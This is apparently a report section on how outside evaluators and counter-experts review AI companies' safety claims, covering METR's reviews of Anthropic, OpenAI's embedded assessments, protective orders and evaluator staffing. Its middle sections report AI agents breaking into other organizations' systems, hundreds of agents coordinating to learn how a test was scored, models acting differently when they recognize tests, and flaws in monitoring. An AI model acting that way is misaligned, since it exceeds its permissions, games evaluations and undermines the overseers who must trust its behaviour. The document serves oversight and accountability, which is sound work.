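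An assigned critic may still be a poor substitute for someone who actually disagrees. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with several versions of a devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. People may dismiss an argument more easily when they know the speaker was told to make it. In the 1977 fusion review, some of the assigned critics did not take the role seriously.

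This research supports Moynihan's view that a challenger should have real doubts, but it doesn't support a panel made up only of doubters. In the experiments, the dissenter was part of a group that held another view, and the group still made the decision. Team B's objectives panel had no such mix of views.

### Adversarial collaboration

Opponents can also try to settle a factual dispute by designing a study together and agreeing beforehand which results would count against each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" for this. A neutral colleague often acts as referee, and the opponents then publish together, including whatever they still disagree about. Mazur's exchange over the New York power line produced testable claims, but nobody ran a study to test them.

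Kahneman used the method on one of his own findings, a 2010 report with Angus Deaton that day-to-day happiness stops rising once income passes a certain level. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published *Income and Emotional Well-being* in 2023. They found the plateau only among the least happy people. Kahneman and Deaton's questions could not distinguish degrees of happiness among people who were already fairly happy, and Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he looked only at averages.

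Theories with more at stake are harder to settle this way. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in *Nature*. Supporters of the two rival theories had agreed on predictions about brain activity, and other researchers tested them on 256 people. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronized activity toward the back of the brain while a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find it. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared, which was mostly absent too. Supporters of both theories still hold them, but now have to explain the failed predictions.

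For an AI capability finding, the company and a counter-expert could agree on the time limit, tools and number of attempts before testing a model. They would also need to agree on what result would show that the model lacks the ability. Neither side could then dismiss the result by saying the other ran the wrong test. But a company that expects to win approval anyway may refuse, like the experts who left Mazur's exchange.

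### Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried a similar exercise on a much broader question, the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the exercise, in which 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half skeptical, discussed the question for about eight weeks in 2023. The concerned participants were specialists, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

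The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent during the project, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the other side's arguments.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, or 5 percent of it.

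Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether AI would do great damage this century, rather than whether it ever would. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the two groups were much closer, with median probabilities of 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group.

The exercise suggests that settling findings about AI capabilities would barely change people's views on the larger risk, even if both sides accepted the results. It doesn't show that opposing experts would fail to agree on the findings themselves, because a counter-expert can rerun a capability test, whereas no test in 2023 could settle what would happen by 2100.

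### Expert judges, long hearings and high stakes

Most of the people who judged experts in these studies were laypeople. The closest evidence on professional judges comes from Kovera's review. She and a colleague varied the quality of a psychologist's research and found that it did not affect whether real judges would admit the research as evidence. In a related study, 95 percent of lawyers said they would try to exclude the research, regardless of its quality, and they rarely planned to ask about its main flaws.

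These results support Miller's proposal to let experts, not just lawyers, question other experts. They are much weaker evidence about a science court, whose judges would be scientists and would surely notice a missing control group more often. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier 2014) found that people who imagined themselves as litigants preferred its version of a science court to other reforms and thought it would be more accurate. The study measured public approval, so it can't show whether such a court would make better decisions.

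Real hearings also last longer than laboratory experiments. Salerno's juries had half an hour to deliberate, while the reactor hearing went on for months. Members of a hearing board can ask for missing documents or recall a witness, which should help them overcome a general distrust of experts. But experts who work for one side for months may become more loyal to it than Murrie's experts did after a 15-minute meeting.

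Murrie's experts earned $400 and believed that real offenders' freedom depended on their scores, yet many still favored the side that hired them. It is hard to guess whether higher stakes would strengthen or weaken this bias. Experts might be more careful if they had to defend their scores in public, but less careful if their income depended on a single company.

A regulator could test some of this directly by giving panels of scientists several company reports, some with serious errors planted in them, and assigning a counter-expert to half the panels. It would then count how many errors each panel caught and how many sound reports each panel rejected. The second count matters because a counter-expert who only made the panel more suspicious would raise both counts.

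## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies already let outsiders check some of their capability findings, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of these evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators are the closest AI equivalent to the counter-experts in the earlier cases, although the companies choose them and negotiate the terms.

### Tests just before release

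The older practice is a short test of a nearly finished model. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4 and lets each outside team use its own methods to assess one capability. For GPT-5, the teams examined the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. In summer 2026, METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models scheme against their developers, each published an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

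These tests begin after the company has trained the model and perhaps used it internally for months. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a publication that calls for outside assessments of training runs, and the group also argues that external testing is meaningful only with embedded evaluators.

The incidents of 2026 support the argument about timing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, before the model's release. In July, during another cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents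 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A test just before release would have come too late for the January incident. It might also have missed the others, because part of the fault lay in the test environment, which an outsider who only queries the model doesn't see.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and by November 5, 2026, it had published four more reviews. The reviewers usually received internal documents and could question Anthropic's staff, but their access varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively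 lightweight.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from spring 2026, examines whether Anthropic had shown that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic argued that the model could not replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

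The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR obtained the questions and found several problems:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 40 percent and one who put it at 1 percent would have ticked the same box.
- Five employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.
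- One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person as a no.
- The survey's introduction told employees that their answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well, partly because of its own controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. And it saw a gap in the argument, because a model that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction could speed up AI progress enormously without fully replacing anyone.

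METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic released the model in February, before those months of public use, so METR's agreement in May does little to show that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time.

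The two organizations exchanged drafts for about seven weeks. METR received the supporting documents on March 6, sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14, and delivered two final versions on April 27. The first assessed the report as it stood. The second assumed that Anthropic would correct the report, as METR expected, by disclosing that one employee had never directly answered and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR (2026) published both versions in May and recommended the first to readers.

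These corrections barely changed the strength of the evidence. METR's larger objections, to the 50 percent answer and the missing argument about other fields, appeared in both versions. METR recommended a bigger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1 percent", but Anthropic was not obliged to run one.

METR (2026) had also reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the claim but doubted that Anthropic's tests for misbehavior were sensitive enough, because the model might recognize a test and behave differently, and the tests had already missed some minor misbehavior. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

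Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August. The break-in happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But the late discovery shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence when nobody has searched thoroughly for them.

Anthropic's discovery of the break-in also suggests a benefit of outside review, since just preparing for one exposed a gap in the company's own investigation. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts of model activity but missed a set of relevant ones, which staff came across while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

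### The Hugging Face investigation

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another AI safety nonprofit. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR says it does not accept payment for risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and computing credits to run them.

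METR published the findings on August 26. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

The researchers could not read all this material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that the field lacked good ways to oversee many AI agents working together. The explanation of motive is probably less reliable than the message counts, because it depends on judgment, whereas a simple program can count messages.

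In other assignments, the evaluators have had more time and a narrower question. In the spring of 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, later did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, the evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

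### From the September pledges to the autumn pilots

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and committed his own company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". On September 29 both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The accord is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

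Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on October 15. The company wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, but that it would let evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at the lowest.

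OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and covered four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the length of their respective projects.

| Company | Assessor | What it examines | Size or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The level of risk, incidents and the company's safety practices | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
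| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | One chapter |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Capabilities, resistance to attack, and whether models behave as intended | Early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
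| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and the quality of its monitoring | For the first question, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks |

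Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. With access to that run, METR can study versions of the model from partway through training, long before a release, which fits the argument about timing.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's program fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objected that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted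 to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees.

Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and their questions but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September promise.

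OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The critics seem right about the promise. An employee can talk to colleagues without asking for approval, and the lack of a standard does not change what Altman said. But the narrow questions may be a strength. Team B's technical panels worked better with the official analysts than the panel on Soviet intentions did, partly because they had something specific to argue about. Apollo Research will similarly assess four specific claims. One is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert oversight during internal use, a claim that a single clear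 example would refute.

Even a narrow question can require broad access. Anthropic's fourth break-in was in a set of transcripts that its own staff had overlooked, and an assessor who had to request specific records would probably not have known to ask for them.

### What evaluators lack compared with a hearing

Of the six questions from the opening section, the new arrangements do best on evidence. Google DeepMind's six outside reviewers worked from public documents, while embedded evaluators can study unreleased models and internal records. The public gets a written report with some passages removed. The challengers are experts, but the company under review selects them, rather than an official or a rival.

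There is also no opposing party. An evaluator tries to reach its own view of the risk rather than make the best case against the company's finding. When METR found the survey on Opus 4.6 inadequate, it turned to other evidence and eventually agreed with Anthropic. That was reasonable for an evaluator, but an opposing expert could have insisted that the company supply the missing evidence. Nobody has the job of challenging the evaluator's conclusions either.

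This matters most when outsiders cannot see the evidence. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* described an investigation that began before the September pledges and was separate from the embedded program. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the question and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might have interpreted it differently.

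There is also no independent judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She read the acceleration report as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish welcomed METR's work and promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy, which leaves Anthropic to decide whether its models crossed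 the threshold.

The company also has no duty to answer. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about its sabotage report, and McCandlish replied publicly in November, but both did so voluntarily. For the survey on Opus 4.6, METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. In a hearing like the one on reactor cooling, a challenger could have asked any of the five who testified why they had changed their answers.

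Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic but cannot require the company to delay a model or run a better survey.

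## How opposing experts get access to confidential and hazardous evidence

Anyone who wanted to contest METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, or to judge the dispute, would need the evidence that Anthropic removed from it. For decades, courts and regulators have let outsiders examine secret material under rules about who sees it, where they see it and what they may say afterward.

### Trade secrets, security and hazardous information

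A trade secret, such as an AI company's recipe for training a model, is valuable because competitors don't know it. If it leaks, the company loses money, and a court can make the person who leaked it pay. An expert who doesn't work for a competitor can usually read it at little risk to the company.

Other information, such as details of the holes that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring system, would help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. The danger from such a flaw mostly ends once the company fixes it, so it justifies a delay in publication more than permanent secrecy. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, need lasting protection, but a reviewer can test a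 model on the company's computers without taking a copy.

Hazardous information, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus more contagious, would itself help someone cause harm. It is dangerous no matter who has it, and neither paying damages nor fixing software can undo a leak. As few people as possible should read it, and all of them should be vetted. The public report should give the result without the instructions.

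A single transcript can contain all three kinds of secret, so a company could cite the virus to withhold the whole document, including a passage that is merely embarrassing. A regulator can make this harder by requiring a separate reason for each passage the company removes.

Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them, which would make a good score meaningless. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation, argues that evaluators and model owners both need privacy, and it explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. In principle, such hardware could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. That would work for a fixed test, but a counter-expert who suspects poor elicitation needs to read what the model did.

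### Protective orders and source-code inspection

In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company usually can't refuse just because they contain trade secrets. It can ask the judge for a protective order, a binding order that lets the other side see confidential material under conditions and penalties. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this. In a dispute over software, the process typically works as follows:

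1. The lawyers negotiate the terms, often starting from a model order such as the one published by the federal court in Northern California, and the judge signs them.
2. The company marks each document with a level of secrecy. "Confidential" documents can go to some of the opponent's employees. Those marked "attorneys' eyes only" go to its outside lawyers and approved experts. Source code has a level of its own.
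3. The opponent names its expert and discloses the expert's recent employers and clients. The company has a week or two to object, for instance because the expert advises a competitor. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.
4. The expert signs a promise to obey the order, then reads the code in a secured room on a computer with no internet connection. The expert can take notes and ask for limited printouts, but can't copy the code.
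5. The opponent can challenge any marking, and the company then has to justify it to the judge.
6. Anyone who breaks the order may have to pay the other side's costs, lose the right to use the evidence or face contempt of court.

Some court orders let an expert testify about source code but not discuss it in public. The defense's expert in a federal criminal case examined the code of the DNA program FST under such an order. The judge lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organization ProPublica, and other scientists could then read the code. Secret evidence also becomes public when a judge relies on it in a ruling, since courts generally require strong reasons to seal material that bears on the outcome.

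Copyright lawsuits have brought this method to AI companies. In 2024 a group of authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. *The New York Times*, in a separate lawsuit, searched the data on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. That November the newspaper's lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased their search data from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. OpenAI denied deleting any evidence and blamed a settings change that the newspaper's side had requested.

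Whatever the cause, OpenAI controlled the machine where its opponents kept their work. Reviewers who have to use a company's computers should have a backup of their work, held by the court or another third party, that the company's engineers can't alter.

### Nuclear security plans and secret courts

American nuclear regulators can let opposing experts see information that would help someone attack a plant. The law restricts this "safeguards information," which includes details of a plant's guards, alarms and barriers. A group opposing a plant's license can ask for it, but must show that it needs the information to argue a specific objection and that its expert is technically competent to use it. The expert must also pass a background check, including an FBI criminal records check, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The licensing board then discusses the material in closed session, and the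 public gets a version without the sensitive details.

In 1977, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission appeal board held that opponents of the Diablo Canyon plant in California could see the relevant parts of its security plan under a protective order if they had a qualified expert. This is probably the best precedent for hazardous AI evidence, because the opponents choose the expert and a board settles disputes over access. Requiring a qualified expert makes sense, since a reader who can't use the information adds risk without helping the review, but it excludes groups that can't find or pay an expert.

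Some courts use a cleared reviewer, an outside expert vetted and authorized to see classified or hazardous information, to argue for someone who can't see it. In Britain, special advocates have represented people in secret hearings on national security deportations since the late 1990s. After reading the secret evidence, an advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person he represents without permission, even to ask whether an incriminating meeting had an innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that the government must tell terrorism suspects whose movements it restricts enough about the allegations to answer them, even if the details stay secret.

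The American court that approves secret surveillance hears mostly from the government. Since 2015 the law has required it to keep a list of outsiders who can get security clearance and to appoint one when a case raises a new or important legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate.

A virologist with a security clearance who contested a finding about biological weapons would have the same problem as a special advocate, because she couldn't show the transcripts to a colleague who knew more about a particular step. A published summary might be enough for other experts to help. For example, if the panel reported that the model had corrected a serious laboratory error in 14 of 20 attempts, other virologists could comment on whether that sort of error usually stops a beginner.

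When the FDA closes part of an advisory committee meeting to protect trade secrets, it must announce the closure and explain why. Federal law makes it a crime for committee members to reveal what they learn. The company's outside critics miss that part of the discussion, so the members have to think of the objections themselves.

### What OpenAI's assessors can see and publish

AI companies set most of these conditions by contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own results from those models and the terms of the agreement itself. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after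 two years, except for trade secrets. A two-year limit suits business plans better than weapon-making instructions, which may be just as dangerous after it expires.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026 gave outsiders more access but little more freedom to publish. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI's staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The CNA article also mentions industry worries that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, which explains some of the precautions.

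By November the terms had improved. The table compares that review with the pilots Apollo Research and Transluce announced. Some details about Apollo come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Internal code and documentation | Code, data, training results and partly trained models that bear on four agreed claims | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
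| Staff | Some technical staff | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | People OpenAI approves in advance |
| What OpenAI can keep out of the public report | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
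| What the assessor can say about the gaps | Could not independently disclose redactions | How redactions affect the conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The last row shows the biggest advance. Readers of the summer review could not tell what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce can warn readers that something is missing, though they can't say what. The ban on publishing results from internal-only models seems too broad, because the most capable systems may be internal and a test result can be important without revealing how the company built the model.

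OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo before any report exists, citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad, but outsiders would find it hard to check that promise, since a damaging log will often contain real secrets too. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, which might show what its staff thought before the company settled on an official answer.

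Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, she may be wrong, so it is reasonable to ask for confirmation, but this lets the company control testimony against itself. In the reactor hearing, Lauben and Rittenhouse contradicted their superiors under questioning. If the hearing had required attestation, the Atomic Energy Commission could have declined to confirm what they said.

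Transluce says it can take a dispute first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted report and can check the public version against it. But a court would give the dispute to a judge with no connection to either side.

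GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disagreements. It also says that working on company premises can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security, which should appeal to companies.

### The October dismissals

A public dispute over the rules on what employees may tell an evaluator arose shortly before these pilots. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the case involved work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

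Korbak had dealt with the Hugging Face investigators on OpenAI's behalf. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

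On October 8 the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that in the letter they denied being the source of a September article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model. According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they also feared the firings would discourage colleagues from speaking freely, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

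OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety groups and that it was finalizing contracts with assessors.

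Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right, because neither side has publicly identified the information at issue. An employee could mishandle secrets while trying to help an evaluator, and a company could enforce its secrecy rules most strictly against its critics. Either way, other employees now have reason to be cautious with evaluators until they know exactly what they may say.

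The November terms give employees a clearer procedure but make it hard to approach an assessor in confidence. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain AI employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients of such reports, and adding them would be a simple improvement.

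### California's lawsuit as a route to evidence

A government can also demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

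California had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. It isn't clear whether OpenAI gave that number in response to the subpoena. The figure counts the company's own reports of losing control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the state's claims.

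News reports on the filing don't mention a protective order. Only the court's docket could confirm whether one exists, but an order now would be early, since the parties usually negotiate one when they start exchanging documents. If the case gets that far, the state would have two powers that the embedded assessors lack: its lawyers could question OpenAI's employees under oath, and its experts could examine the agents' logs under conditions set by a judge.

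A lawsuit is still a poor substitute for regular review. It examines past conduct, can take years and may end in a settlement that leaves most of the evidence secret. The judge would decide whether OpenAI broke California law, not whether its next model can do something dangerous.

### Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence

Some evidence will stay secret under any of these arrangements. A regulator could then require the company to limit its claim to what an independent reviewer could check. If a company says that its agents never tried to disable their monitoring during three months of internal use, but withholds the logs for the third month, its claim should cover only the first two months. Similarly, conclusions drawn from Transluce's public report should apply only to OpenAI's released models.

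This rule gives the company a reason to disclose more if it needs the wider claim. For example, if it must show that all three months were safe before it can release the model, the missing month will delay the release. Otherwise, the company can accept the narrower wording and keep its logs private. A company that responsibly withholds a recipe for a weapon could restore the full claim by showing the evidence to a cleared reviewer, so the rule need not punish it for withholding the recipe.

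The reviewer might not need to read everything. Suppose a company reports that its model failed all 200 attempts at a hazardous laboratory task, when it succeeded in ten. A reviewer who reads 60 of the 200 transcripts, picked at random, has less than a 3 percent chance of missing all ten successes. But if the model succeeded only once, the chance of missing it is 70 percent, so a reviewer would need to read all 200 to confirm that the model never succeeded.

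## Who can serve as a counter-expert on frontier AI

A reviewer reading transcripts of a hazardous laboratory task needs to know enough biology to judge them and enough about AI models to tell whether the testers elicited the tested model's best performance. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, and some of those who do already work for AI companies.

### How many people there are

Andrew Freedman told NPR that the AI evaluation field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators. The best-known organizations are small. METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), while the leading AI companies employ thousands. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific work, had grown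 from eight people to about 30 that year.

If the field has 25 to 50 organizations with an average of 10 to 40 employees each, it employs 250 to 2,000 people, including managers, fundraisers and those who test models for ordinary business use. If a fifth of them could contest a finding about biology, cybersecurity or automated AI research, there would be 50 to 400 potential counter-experts across all three subjects. Only the number of organizations comes from someone who works in the field. The other figures are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

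Other published figures are no better. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's claim that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 on AI safety. The safety figure looks too low unless it leaves out the companies' own safety teams. Comparing METR with a company's whole workforce is also unfair, since most of that workforce doesn't test for dangerous abilities.

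A count of the tests themselves is more solid evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The companies ran 68 percent of the evaluations. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card, and the same few outside groups appear repeatedly. The count gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a month's work, so it can't show how much effort each side made.

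The shortage probably differs by field:

- **Biology.** Universities and public health agencies employ many virologists with no tie to an AI company. They could judge whether a model's advice would help a beginner, but most have little practice at eliciting a model's abilities.
- **Cybersecurity.** Security firms and governments employ plenty of skilled attackers, though some of those firms also buy from AI companies or sell to them.
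- **Automated AI research.** This is likely the hardest field to staff, because the people who best know what a researcher at a leading AI company does all day have worked at one.

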